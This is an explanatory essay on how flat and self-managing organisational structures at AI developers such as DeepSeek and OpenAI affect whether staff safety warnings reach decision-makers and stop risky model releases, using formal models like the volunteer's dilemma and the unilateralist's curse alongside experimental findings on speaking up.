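# Flat and self-managing structures and the escalation of safety concerns inside AI developers

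## What flat and self-managing mean, and how AI developers are organised

A flat organisation has few layers of management between its most junior staff and the top. A self-managing organisation goes further by formally giving individuals or teams throughout the firm the power to make decisions that managers usually make. Both contrast with hierarchy, in which people higher up can direct and overrule those below. Researchers have studied looser alternatives to hierarchy since at least the early 1960s, and companies have kept trying them, usually because they hope to react faster or make better use of what their staff know.

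Frontier developers are companies that train AI models among the most capable available. Some of them run their research in this loose way, or say they do. They also have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release and whether to halt work that has gone wrong. The first person to see the danger is often an engineer or a tester without the power to act on it. Escalation means moving the safety concern from that person to someone who has that power. It isn't obvious whether a flat structure makes this easier. Having fewer managers means fewer people can suppress a warning, but it may also leave nobody responsible for answering one.

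### Four meanings of "flat"

People use the word for at least four different things, and a company can have any of them without the rest.

"Flat" literally means having few layers of management. A founder who personally directs twenty engineers runs a company with hardly any layers, but may still make every decision in it. The word can also mean having no fixed bosses, so that staff choose their projects and no particular person assigns or reviews their work. It can also describe how decision rights are distributed, meaning who may make, block or reverse a given decision. Quite often it refers only to informality, such as few titles, little paperwork and a chief executive who replies to anyone's messages.

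The number of management layers is especially easy to confuse with how widely decision rights are spread. In *Self-managing organizations*, a review of 95 articles on less hierarchical ways of organising, Lee and Edmondson (2017) point out that authority can move downwards while the number of layers stays the same. One of their examples is Toyota's production system, which gave front-line workers more autonomy inside an otherwise bureaucratic company.

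Lee and Edmondson define self-managing organisations more narrowly than everyday talk of flatness suggests. These organisations, they write, "radically decentralize authority in a formal and systematic way throughout the organization". Letting a team make its own choices isn't formal decentralisation if its manager can take those choices back. Nor does one self-managed team inside an ordinary company qualify, because the change must apply throughout the organisation. A self-managing organisation replaces the reporting relationship between manager and subordinate with defined decision rights for every employee, which nobody can override merely by being the boss. Lee and Edmondson compare the ordinary firm to feudalism, where most people own no land, and the self-managing firm to a system of property rights for all.

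The comparison is useful for thinking about safety because property rights protect bad owners as well as good ones. If the person with the right to launch a product is wrong about its risks, a more senior colleague cannot simply overrule them. Blocking the launch requires another role with the right to do so, and someone must have created that role beforehand.

Holacracy, the best-known packaged system of self-management, shows that a company can remove its managers and still keep a lot of structure. The software company Ternary developed it, and the online retailer Zappos adopted it in 2013. Zappos formally abolished people managers and used written role definitions to direct the work. Each role had stated responsibilities, and whoever filled it had full autonomy over how to carry them out. Work groups held regular "governance meetings", where any member could propose a change to a role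 or a new policy for the group, and a change needed the group's consent. Lee and Edmondson report that after two years the average employee held 7.4 roles, up from one. They attribute the increase mainly to finer role definitions rather than a drastic increase in workload. The roles still formed a kind of formal hierarchy, because the responsibilities of some groups included those of smaller subgroups.

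So Zappos combined "no managers" with a great deal of documentation. The tomato processor Morning Star also puts responsibilities in writing, but through contracts that employees negotiate with one another. These contracts set out each person's responsibilities and measures of performance, and employees renegotiate them at least once a year. Elected committees settle pay and disputes. In either company, an employee with a worry could, at least in principle, look up whose responsibility it was.

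The computer games company Valve has much less of this. Its handbook tells new employees that nobody reports to anybody else and that they have the power to approve projects and ship products. Giving employees the power to ship does not give them the power to stop a colleague from shipping. Lee and Edmondson add that informal status hierarchies have considerable influence on decisions at Valve, which means that some people's objections count for more than others', though no chart shows whose.

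Status matters here because much of what keeps people quiet at work is not part of the formal structure. Lee and Edmondson describe unwritten rules about speaking that tend to accompany formal hierarchy, such as not criticising the manager's ideas and not going over one's boss's head. Removing the boss removes the person these rules are about, but whether people also stop following them is an empirical question.

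### From noticing to restarting

Escalation is easier to study as six steps, because the same structure can help at one step and do harm at another.

1. Notice. Someone recognises that a test result, a shortcut or a plan is dangerous.
2. Speak. That person tells somebody. Researchers use the word voice for raising a concern, objection or suggestion at work when nothing requires it. Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act, either inside the organisation (internal) or outside it (external).
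3. Reach someone with power. The concern arrives at a person who can do something about it. An independent reporting line, under which safety staff answer to someone other than the head of the work they check, exists to keep this route open.
4. Decide. Someone weighs the concern and rules on it. At a frontier developer the safety framework may bear on this: these are the developer's published rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides.
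5. Stop. The work actually halts. Stop authority is the recognised right to halt an activity at once, without first winning agreement. Whoever has it can go straight from noticing to stopping and leave the argument for afterwards.
6. Restart. Someone judges that the problem is solved, or that the concern was mistaken, and lets the work resume. If nobody clearly holds this right, the first person to go back to work has ended the stop.

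Two ideas from psychology apply mostly to the early steps of escalation. Psychological safety is the shared belief that one can speak up or admit error without punishment or humiliation. Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person to do less when others could also act. Flat structures might increase both, with opposite effects on whether people speak up. A researcher with no boss has less to fear from speaking up, but also has more colleagues of equal standing who could do it instead.

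An engineer might discover, two days before a release, that the new model gives usable help with making a biological weapon. In a company with five layers, the engineer tells a manager, who tells another manager, and anyone along the way who has a deadline can soften the message or withhold it. But someone at the top knows that they are responsible for the release date. In a flat company, the engineer can post the finding where everyone will see it within the hour. Forty people may read it and agree that it looks serious, but the release may still go ahead because each of them assumes the decision is someone else's. A company could also have both weaknesses, with slow channels upward and no one clearly responsible for the decision.

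### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, called the company "entirely bottom-up" in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Liang said it generally did not define roles in advance, had no hierarchies or separate departments, and let anyone on the team use its computing cluster at any time without approval. However, Liang added that when an idea shows potential, "we do allocate resources top-down".

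One of DeepSeek's best-known inventions depended on both individual initiative and company backing. A young researcher had been looking at how the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, had evolved, and thought of designing an alternative. The researcher needed no permission for this, but the company then had to decide to back the idea. It formed a team, which spent months getting the design to work. The resulting method cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the common design needs.

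Two years later, Liang described much the same arrangement in a four-hour meeting, minutes of which leaked in late July 2026. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't do overtime* (Royle, 2026) quotes him as saying of the staff, "No one manages them." Staff have no performance targets, and the company tries to limit assigned work to at most half their time. According to Liang, a vision holds the company together, and "that vision isn't even written down".

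The meeting was with investors, as Sinocism (2026) and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* both make clear, although Royle calls it a discussion with staff. This affects how far the remarks can be relied on, because Liang was explaining to people with money at stake why a relaxed company would do better research. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, a translated selection of the questions and answers, includes a warning that Liang has not confirmed the recording. The description of DeepSeek as a company without bosses therefore rests largely on its founder's word, and its researchers might describe it differently.

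Even on his own account, Liang holds a lot of the power at DeepSeek. He personally put 20 billion yuan into a funding round of a little over 50 billion, according to Sinocism. He told the investors that the central goals are a collective decision, but ChinaTalk also describes him as concentrating on "saying no" to projects outside the main mission. He can evidently halt the company's plans too. After the leak, he was reportedly so angry that he paused a new funding round and postponed plans for a stock-market listing.

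The company is not self-managing by Lee and Edmondson's definition, since little about it is formal. Staff have wide freedom because the founder thinks research needs it, and he could withdraw it without amending any written rule. Liang spends his days reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions like any other researcher, so someone with a concern could probably raise it with him quickly, but what happened next would depend on his judgement. ChinaTalk observes that the dangers of highly capable AI never came up in the four-hour investor meeting, though that may be the wrong place to look for them. If the company really works without a rulebook, a worried researcher has to persuade Liang without any agreed threshold to point to.

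### OpenAI since 2025

The fullest inside description of OpenAI's working culture comes from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who joined in May 2024, helped launch the coding tool Codex and left in June 2025. French-Owen's July 2025 blog post (quoted at length in Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*) describes a company where ideas came from the bottom up. French-Owen asked about the plan for the next quarter and learned that there wasn't one. Small groups started projects "without asking permission", and others joined if the work looked promising. Three or four rival Codex prototypes were circulating before the company pushed for a launch. French-Owen traced this culture to OpenAI's origins, writing that the company "started like Los Alamos", as a group of scientists and tinkerers, and then happened to produce a hugely popular consumer product (quoted in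 Willison, 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*).

OpenAI had no central planning committee for its software, and decisions typically fell to "whichever team plans to do the work", as Futurism's *Moved Fast and Broke Things* quotes French-Owen. This led to duplicated work, and French-Owen counted about half a dozen separate libraries for jobs such as managing queues. If OpenAI handled a risky release the same way, the people keenest to go ahead would make the decision. But French-Owen was writing about code, and OpenAI has written rules for assessing dangerous models, so it may not decide on releases this way.

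Employees could act on their own initiative more freely than they could get information. Nearly all communication ran through the messaging service Slack, but in separate workspaces with layered permissions, and French-Owen regularly read news about the company in the press before OpenAI had announced it internally. A company that keeps secrets from its own staff as well as from competitors may let everyone speak and still have trouble at the noticing stage, because an engineer can't object to a project without knowing that it exists.

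French-Owen's account is now well over a year old, and OpenAI has changed a good deal since. It grew from about 1,000 people to 3,000 during his stay, and to roughly 4,500 by July 2026, according to *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart that names more than 30 people with power there.

The way OpenAI allocates computing power suggests a more centralised company than the blog post does. Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits to start a project, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report that drew on ten current and former employees. People close to the company said executives had often refused credits to researchers who worked on anything other than language models, or had given them too little to test their ideas. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left in January 2026 after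 leaders turned down his appeals for more computing power and staff. That disagreement ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said long-term research still took most of the company's computing power, "with hundreds of bottom-up projects".

Chen and the critics may both be right. French-Owen worked on a product close to the centre of the company's plans, while many of the complaints came from people outside it. One person familiar with OpenAI's research said that life outside the central teams "becomes increasingly political". Staff can probably still start projects freely, but expanding them probably depends more and more on a few executives. Liang says that staff at DeepSeek don't need approval even for the computing power to run a first experiment.

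The reorganisations of 2026 point the same way. In July, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). This appears to move safety away from an independent reporting line, though much depends on whom safety staff can go to when they disagree with the vice-president. The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). By late August the company's president, Greg Brockman, was running day-to-day operations under the chief executive, Sam Altman (Parekh, 2026, *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO*, citing The Verge). Only weeks earlier, Palazzolo had described Brockman as spending most of his time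 writing code.

In November OpenAI broke up its separate robotics team, as *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) first reported. *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026) reports that the robotics researchers now answer to Chen, and that the applied robotics and hardware groups have moved into a division under Brockman. Altman had been publicly recruiting for the team five months earlier. Leaders who can dissolve a team and reassign its members have the ordinary powers of a hierarchy, even if those members were free to choose their experiments.

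Staff also have some power over leaders. In October 2026, Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages to report how employees got Brockman to give way. This kind of influence depends on many employees objecting openly within the company, so it suits concerns that many colleagues already share. A lone tester who finds an alarming result two days before a release would need a faster way to raise it.

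### Loose teams under strong leaders

Researchers at both companies have a great deal of say over what they work on, but much less over money, large amounts of computing power or the fate of their own team. A founder or a handful of executives make those decisions, with a board formally above them. Neither company therefore fits the textbook idea of self-management, and research on self-managing firms such as Zappos or Morning Star applies only in part. Those firms took authority away from managers and set out in writing where it went, whereas the AI developers have mostly left authority at the top and relaxed the supervision below it.

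This arrangement could work reasonably well for safety concerns, because there are few middle managers in the way and someone has the authority to stop the work. It could equally work poorly, because that person is usually also the one most committed to the company's success, and informal access to them depends on standing and temperament. It is hard to tell from an organisation chart which effect is stronger.

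At Google DeepMind, the most powerful person in the laboratory did not have the final say. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, sold the company to Google to get resources for research without having to raise them himself. According to ChinaTalk, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, the laboratory became more entangled in Google's corporate structure than he had expected, and he lost the sole deciding vote over what it produced. Hassabis resigned from Google in August 2026. A researcher in a laboratory of that kind could fully persuade its head, and the decision would still rest with someone else.

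## What formal models predict about warnings and stop decisions

Each extra person a warning has to convince lowers its chance of success, and we can calculate the drop with simple arithmetic. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have used models of this kind to study who speaks up, whose messages arrive and which projects go ahead. Nobody has measured the necessary probabilities inside an AI developer, so the models' figures are illustrative. They still help identify which features of an organisation make a large difference and which hardly matter.

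### A warning that climbs a chain

Suppose that n managers stand between the engineer who notices a danger and the person who can act on it, and that each manager passes the warning on with probability p, independently of the others. The warning arrives only if all of them pass it on, which happens with probability p^n. With four managers and p = 0.8, about 59% of warnings are lost, even though each manager passes on 80% of the warnings they receive.

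This is the usual argument for having fewer layers, and it is correct but incomplete, because the quality of the managers matters as much as their number. Four managers who each pass on 95% of warnings deliver 81% of them, slightly more than a single manager who passes on 80%. If one of those four passes on only 30%, the figure drops to 26%. Removing that manager would raise it to 86%, while removing the other three would raise it only to 30%.

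A second route helps more than a shorter chain. Cutting the four managers to two raises the chance that a warning arrives from 41% to 64%. Keeping all four and adding an independent reporting line that carries 80% of warnings raises the chance to 88%, because a warning is lost only if both routes fail.

A warning that reaches the top may still be ignored. If the person there acts on a fraction a of the warnings they receive, the chance that work stops is a × p^n. At DeepSeek, where Liang Wenfeng sits in on group discussions, n may often be zero, which makes the chance equal to a. A founder with no managers in between who acts on 41% of warnings stops dangerous work about as often as a chief executive who acts on every warning but receives them through four managers in turn, each of whom passes on 80%.

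The model's weakest assumption is that p stays the same when the number of layers changes. Economists have argued that managers should pass more up in a taller hierarchy, since someone above will recheck it. Psychologists expect managers to pass less up, because they fear a bad evaluation or feel they can't influence the outcome. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested this on 9,765 assessments of employees' ideas at a large European consumer-goods company. Middle managers in business units with steeper hierarchies were less likely to send an idea up for consideration across the company. Hierarchy made no visible difference to ideas that the same managers could settle locally with their peers.

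In a follow-up laboratory study, people passed far fewer ideas upward when they believed their efforts gave them little control over the result, while fear of criticism played a minor part. The field evidence is limited because the company had only three main business units, and other differences between them could have affected the result. The ideas were also suggestions for products and processes, not warnings. But if warnings behave the same way, p^n with a fixed p understates how much layers reduce the chance that a warning gets through. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.7 in a chain of four managers, that chance falls from 41% to 24%.

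Many companies discourage staff from going over their boss's head despite such losses. Friebel and Raith (2004), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, offer an explanation other than saving executives' time. Their model has a head of the firm, a manager and a worker. The manager chooses and trains the worker, who might turn out good enough to take the manager's job. If the manager is bad at the job and the worker is good, the worker tries to tell the head. The message gets through with probability φ, which ranges from 0 under a strict chain of command to 1 under complete openness. A bad manager who foresees being reported has a reason to hire someone who could never be a replacement.

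The strength of that reason also depends on g, the chance that a bad manager's unit performs well with a good worker, and h, the chance that it performs well with a bad one. The bad manager keeps the job if the unit performs well and no message about the manager gets through. The probability of this is (1 − φ) × g with a good worker and h with a bad one, so the bad worker is the safer choice whenever φ is greater than 1 − h/g. If g is 0.4 and h is 0.2, the threshold is 0.5, so a bad manager is safer with a bad worker once staff have more than an even chance of being heard.

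A firm that bans employees from going over their boss's head therefore loses some information but gets better recruits. Friebel and Raith prove that a complete ban beats complete openness when three conditions all hold: the head has no control over the manager's hiring, the future counts for no more than the present, and openness has no benefit apart from exposing bad managers. Their supporting evidence is modest, consisting largely of remarks from the management literature, along with a survey of 305 firms in which only 9% had staff appraise their superiors.

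The last condition fails where work is dangerous. Friebel and Raith's model has a term, ω, for every other benefit of open communication, and the best value of φ rises with ω. The benefit of hearing early about a dangerous AI model belongs in that term. So although the model often helps explain why companies insist on a chain of command, it also implies that an open line for safety concerns is better if those concerns are valuable enough. Friebel and Raith also discuss ways to make openness less threatening to managers, such as moving hiring to a central department or never promoting people into their own boss's job. In a firm with no managers' jobs to lose, the problem should mostly disappear, though colleagues may still compete for status.

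### A warning that anyone could give

Organizations without a chain of command face a different difficulty. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled it as a game, now named after his paper *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), and linked it to diffusion of responsibility. In the game, N people all see the same danger. If at least one of them speaks, everyone gains b. Anyone who speaks personally loses c, which is smaller than b. Each person decides without knowing what the others will do.

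Let q be the probability that a given person stays silent. Someone who speaks is sure of the benefit b but bears the cost c, which leaves b − c. Someone who stays silent gets b unless all N − 1 others are silent too, which is worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average. If people are undecided between speaking and staying silent, these amounts must be equal, so q^(N−1) = c/b and q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that nobody speaks is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

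Suppose the burden of speaking is a fifth of the benefit, so that c/b = 0.2. Someone who is the only person to know always speaks, because b is larger than c. With two people, each speaks 80% of the time and both stay silent 4% of the time. With ten people, each speaks only 16% of the time, and the chance of complete silence is about 17%. Extra witnesses make complete silence more likely because the drop in each person's chance of speaking outweighs the larger number of possible speakers.

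The chance that everyone stays silent levels off as the group grows, however. It is 19% with forty people and never exceeds c/b, which is 20% here. Making it less risky to speak up helps much more than shrinking the group. If better protection cuts c/b to 0.05, ten people all stay silent less than 4% of the time, which is lower than the rate for two people at the original ratio.

On these numbers, a warning is also more likely to reach the decision-maker in a flat company than in a tall one. Ten colleagues who can all post to a channel that the decision-maker reads produce a warning 83% of the time, while a warning gets through the chain of four managers 41% of the time. Each manager would have to pass on more than 95% of warnings to match the flat company. This comparison favours the chain, because it assumes that the engineer at the bottom always speaks up.

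The game also has solutions in which one particular person always speaks and everyone else relies on them. Diekmann (1993) points out that groups usually can't reach these without coordination. An organisation can coordinate by naming the person whose job it is to speak. Ordinary hierarchies do this by default, because a team's manager is responsible for the team, but a company without managers has to do it deliberately. The written roles at Zappos would allow this, while Valve's general permission to approve and ship doesn't specify who should speak.

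Partial remedies have less effect. If everyone who speaks shares the burden, people speak more often, but Weesie and Franzen find that larger groups still fall short of what would be best for them. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that the chance of nobody volunteering still rises with group size when people volunteer anonymously and only one of the volunteers has to act. Letting people see what others are doing doesn't solve the problem either. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) shows that people then have a reason to wait and hope that someone else goes first, and the delay is itself harmful. Two days before a release, waiting to see who replies in the channel could use up most of the time in which a reply would help.

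Real groups do better than the formula suggests. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested the game in a laboratory with groups of different sizes. People in larger groups volunteered less often, as predicted, but groups in which nobody volunteered became rarer as size increased, when the formula predicts they should become more common. So the 17% shouldn't be taken literally. The experiment still supports the prediction that each person becomes less likely to act as the group grows, which matters a great deal if only one or two people can understand the alarming result.

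### Who may release and who may block

Whether a warning stops a release also depends on whose agreement the release requires. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of combining the judgements of people who make mistakes. It calls a structure a polyarchy if a project goes ahead when any one person accepts it, and a hierarchy if everyone must accept it. With the same people, a polyarchy always accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

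Suppose five reviewers at an AI developer judge a model independently, and each passes an unsafe model with probability 0.2 and blocks a safe one with probability 0.1. If any one of them can release the model alone, an unsafe model goes out unless all five reject it. They all reject it with probability 0.8^5, or 33%, so it goes out 67% of the time. If any one of them can block the model alone, an unsafe model goes out only when all five pass it, which has probability 0.2^5, or 0.03%.

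Between the two extremes lie rules that require some number k of the N reviewers to approve. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general formula. If each reviewer approves with probability x, the chance that at least k approve is the sum, for every j from k to N, of C(N, j) × x^j × (1 − x)^(N−j). C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of N. For unsafe models x is 0.2 and for safe ones it is 0.9, which gives these results for five reviewers:

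| Approvals required | Unsafe model goes out | Safe model stays back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone may release) | 67% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 3 (majority) | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 5 (anyone may block) | 0.03% | 41% |

Majority rule beats a single reviewer on both kinds of error, but whether it is the best rule depends on how common unsafe models are and how much harm they do. Sah and Stiglitz combine these into one number, β, which is the share of unsafe projects times the loss from accepting one, divided by the share of safe projects times the gain from accepting one. With these five reviewers, majority rule is best when β is between about 0.04 and 1.4. Requiring four approvals is best between about 1.4 and 51, and above that every reviewer should have a veto. If one model in ten is unsafe, giving everyone a veto is best when the loss from releasing an unsafe model is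 more than about 460 times the gain from releasing a safe one. A ratio that high would be absurd for a buggy chat feature, but it seems easily possible for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

The rule that anyone may release is especially bad because a harmful release becomes more likely as the group grows. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) made this problem well known. In the paper's model, N people each want only what is good for everyone, and each can take some action alone. If the action is harmful, and each person independently has probability p of wrongly judging it good, then someone takes it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.2 and N = 5, this gives the 67% in the table. This happens even if nobody is greedy or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and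 in a larger group that person tends to be further from the truth.

In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, an action has a true value of −1, and people's estimates of it scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 1. If any of four people can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does so by mistake is about 50%. One remedy is for everyone to require a margin of safety. If the values of possible actions are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two people should each act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four people only when it exceeds 1. Another remedy is to let one person decide, chosen by an arbitrary trait such as height. Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend this, but it removes the bias, and in their simulation it does nearly as well as the calculated margins. This is a rather strong argument for having somebody in charge. In the five-reviewer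 example, a boss with no better judgement than anyone else cuts unsafe releases from 67% to 20%, because the other four can no longer release the model.

These results depend on who can release or block a model, however many layers the company has. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a hierarchy is any group in which everyone must agree, even if nobody is anyone else's superior. Five equal colleagues who can each block a release are therefore a hierarchy, while a company with five layers, any of which can ship a model on its own authority, is a polyarchy. If that company removed four layers but kept the same five people deciding under the same rule, its odds of an unsafe release would not change. Requiring all five to agree, without changing the organisation chart, could cut that risk from 67% to 0.03%.

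The chain of managers is also a unanimity rule for warnings, since any manager can stop a warning by not passing it on. A safe design would give warnings many routes and require many approvals for releases. Traditional companies tend to send both warnings and release decisions through the same chain, while very loosely structured ones may let anyone raise concerns or release a product. To combine wide freedom to object with tight control over releases, an organisation must be decentralised and centralised at once, which the sociologist Charles Perrow doubted was possible in the riskiest industries.

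In theory, a rule that everyone must approve a project is the same as a rule that anyone may block it. In practice, Sah and Stiglitz note, a unit with a veto has to tell the other units what it has rejected, whereas a unit that can accept projects alone need not tell anyone anything. In a company with three or four rival prototypes in circulation, as OpenAI had before it launched Codex, a veto that only one team hears about may stop only one prototype.

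### Shared blind spots

The 0.03% in the table depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently, and reviewers at the same company probably don't. They may have trained in the same places, run the same tests and read the same summary of the results. Suppose one unsafe model in ten has a flaw that none of the five can see. Each reviewer's overall error rate stays at 20% if they pass the other unsafe models with probability 0.11. The rule that anyone may block now lets through 10% of unsafe models, roughly three hundred times as many as before. Majority rule lets through 11%, and the rule that anyone may release lets through 50%.

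Release rights still make a large difference in this version, but the choice between a majority and a full veto hardly matters for unsafe models, and the full veto still holds back 41% of the safe ones. Adding more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't help, but adding one veto-holder with different methods would. If that person catches 80% of unsafe models, including 80% of those the others can't detect, the share that gets through drops from 10% to 2%. Bostrom and colleagues similarly note that majority voting corrects for people's biases only if those biases are at least partly independent. In a flat company with a strong common culture, agreement among many colleagues may therefore be little more informative than one person's opinion.

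### Reviewers who adjust, and reviewers who keep quiet

Reviewers also adapt to the rule. Sah and Stiglitz show that they become stricter when nobody will recheck their approvals and more lenient when someone will. This narrows the gap between the rules but is unlikely to close it. If five reviewers become careless because the others will also check, and each passes half of all unsafe models, the rule that anyone may block still lets through only 3%. If reviewers who can release alone become twice as careful, and each passes only 10%, the group still releases 41% of unsafe models.

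In one version of their model, the adjustment reverses the ranking. When fewer than half of the projects are good, the polyarchy is more profitable, because its members apply higher standards and a second member can still approve a good project that the first rejected. That version assumes that a bad project loses as much as a good one gains. This assumption fits a company choosing among product ideas much better than one deciding whether to release a model that might cause a disaster.

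Vetoes are more at risk from reviewers staying silent than from reviewers being too lenient. A reviewer who blocks a launch annoys colleagues and delays the company, while everyone shares the benefit of avoiding harm. Weesie and Franzen use a committee member's decision to veto as an example of the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that all five reviewers can see that a model is unsafe, that any one of them may block it, and that the personal burden of blocking it is a fifth as large as the benefit to the reviewer. The chance that nobody blocks it is 0.2^(5/4), or 13%. So five reviewers who all recognize the danger may be more likely to let the model through than five honest but fallible reviewers taking a majority vote, who do so 5.8% of the time.

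Much then depends on whether silence counts as approval. If a release goes ahead unless someone objects, a reviewer can do nothing and leave the objecting to others. If it needs five signatures, a reviewer who wants to leave the objecting to others has to sign a statement they believe is false. Most people find that harder, and it leaves a record. The two rules are mathematically equivalent in Sah and Stiglitz's model, but a nervous junior employee would probably act differently under them.

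Objecting is also riskier for some people than for others. A senior researcher with savings and offers from other companies risks less than a new recruit whose visa depends on the job. In one solution of the volunteer's dilemma, the person with least to lose always speaks and the rest rely on them, as seems to happen in many workplaces. In another, each person speaks with some probability. If there are two people, and speaking would set them back by 10% and 40% of the benefit, the one with less to lose stays silent 40% of the time and the other only 10%, because each must be silent just often enough to keep the other undecided. Real people seem unlikely to behave this way. The more realistic danger is that everyone relies on a respected senior colleague who hasn't seen the test result.

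Sometimes nobody objects to a false claim because nobody knows enough to disprove it. In *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms*, Friebel and Guriev (2005) describe a company with four units. All four fail, but the chief executive tells outsiders that three succeeded. If every unit reports straight to the chief executive, each knows only about its own failure, which is consistent with the claim. If two supervisors oversee two units each, each supervisor knows of two failures and can prove the claim is false. The executive then has to pay both supervisors to stay silent, which makes lying more expensive. Friebel and Guriev conclude that manipulation is easier in flat companies.

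The argument assumes that the units don't share information, so it has less force in a flat company where everyone can read everything. OpenAI's layered permissions, as French-Owen described them, are closer to that assumption. If four teams each test an AI model for one kind of danger and report separately to an executive, none of them knows enough to contradict a reassuring summary of all the results. Middle managers can fail to pass on warnings, but they can also be the only people besides the executive who have seen warnings from more than one team.

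Sharing power with staff doesn't always make them more candid either. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) models a boss and a better-informed subordinate whose goals differ somewhat. When two activities reinforce each other, the boss can always get more informative reports by letting the subordinate control part of the work. When the activities are substitutes, sharing control makes the reports less informative. Giving testers control over testing might therefore improve what they tell the person who decides on release, if thorough testing makes a release more valuable. It might have the opposite effect if testing and product work mainly compete for the same people and computing power.

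### Vetoes that everyone has

If blocking were easy and free of risk, too many safe models would be held back. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse applies equally when any one person can stop a good project, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Five reviewers who each block one safe model in ten will together hold back 41% of safe models, and ten reviewers will hold back 65%. If a company gave all of its 1,000 employees a veto and wanted to hold back no more than a tenth of its safe models, each employee would have to raise a false alarm less than about once in ten thousand releases. Managers who see good work blocked every month will find ways around the veto or abolish it. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* finds that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually inefficient, which is consistent with the good performance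 of requiring three or four approvals out of five.

But wrongly blocking a release does less harm than the percentages suggest if the company can review the model again the following week. A wrong release is harder to correct, particularly if the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download. Bostrom and colleagues say the problem they describe is worse when an action is irreversible. This supports giving many people the right to call a short halt and far fewer the right to end the halt, so that a false alarm only delays the project by days.

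Taking a warning outside the company is harder to undo, and here the theory favors restraint. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in such situations hold back roughly enough to cancel the curse, for example by imagining a vote among everyone who could do the same thing. They concede that this would probably have told Daniel Ellsberg not to leak the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of US involvement in Vietnam, since most colleagues with the same clearance presumably disapproved, and that it isn't clear the principle would have improved history. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its case against them on that second concession.

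Their best reply is that the curse may have offset excessive deference. If people are already too reluctant to act alone, a little recklessness brings them closer to the right level of willingness, and advising them to conform would make matters worse. They also suggest that the imaginary vote could include outsiders whom the secret affects, and that such a vote might have favoured Ellsberg. A potential whistleblower at an AI developer would thus have to judge whether colleagues are silent because they have looked at the evidence and disagree, or because each is waiting for someone else to speak up.

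## What controlled experiments show about speaking up and refusing

People are less likely to raise a problem when they think their colleagues know about it too. Hussain, Shu and colleagues found this in a workplace survey and two experiments, reported in *The voice bystander effect* (2019). These people may be willing to speak but believe they would be telling the manager nothing new, whereas people in the volunteer's dilemma want to avoid the burden of speaking.

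### Open secrets

The survey covered 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, according to a summary by Maryland Smith Research (2019). Employees were less willing to speak up about problems they saw as open secrets. This doesn't establish much on its own, because the cause could run the other way. People who have kept quiet about a fault may find it comforting to think that everyone knows. Or earlier complaints that got nowhere may have both made the fault widely known and discouraged others from raising it.

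The experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers varied what participants believed about other people's knowledge. In one, 163 undergraduates worked in a laboratory version of a hierarchy. In the other, 440 working adults in the United States responded to a scenario. Both experiments supported the survey result. In all three studies, the result held after the researchers adjusted for how safe people felt speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference.

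A company could therefore remove most of the reasons for fear, and employees might still stay silent. Hussain and colleagues also argue that the effect is strongest when employees' peers have good relationships with the manager, because employees can then easily assume that one of those peers has told the manager. This fits a company with an approachable founder fairly well. A researcher at DeepSeek, for example, could reasonably suppose that somebody else had already told Liang Wenfeng about an alarming test result.

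Both experiments with people involved some kind of hierarchy, so neither compared a flat group with a tall one. The prediction that flat companies suffer more is an inference from their tendency to share information widely and give staff easy access to leaders. If it is right, protecting people who speak up would only partly solve the problem. Staff would also need a way to see whether anyone had reported a given concern, such as a shared log.

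### Refusing an order

People find it harder to object when someone in authority has already told them to carry on. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who ran 23 versions of one experiment in 1961 and 1962, nearly all at Yale University. A volunteer playing a "teacher" gave a "learner" what seemed to be electric shocks, and an experimenter told the volunteer to keep raising the voltage. The shocks were fake, and the learner was usually an actor. In the standard version, 25 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts, although they could hear the learner screaming in the next room.

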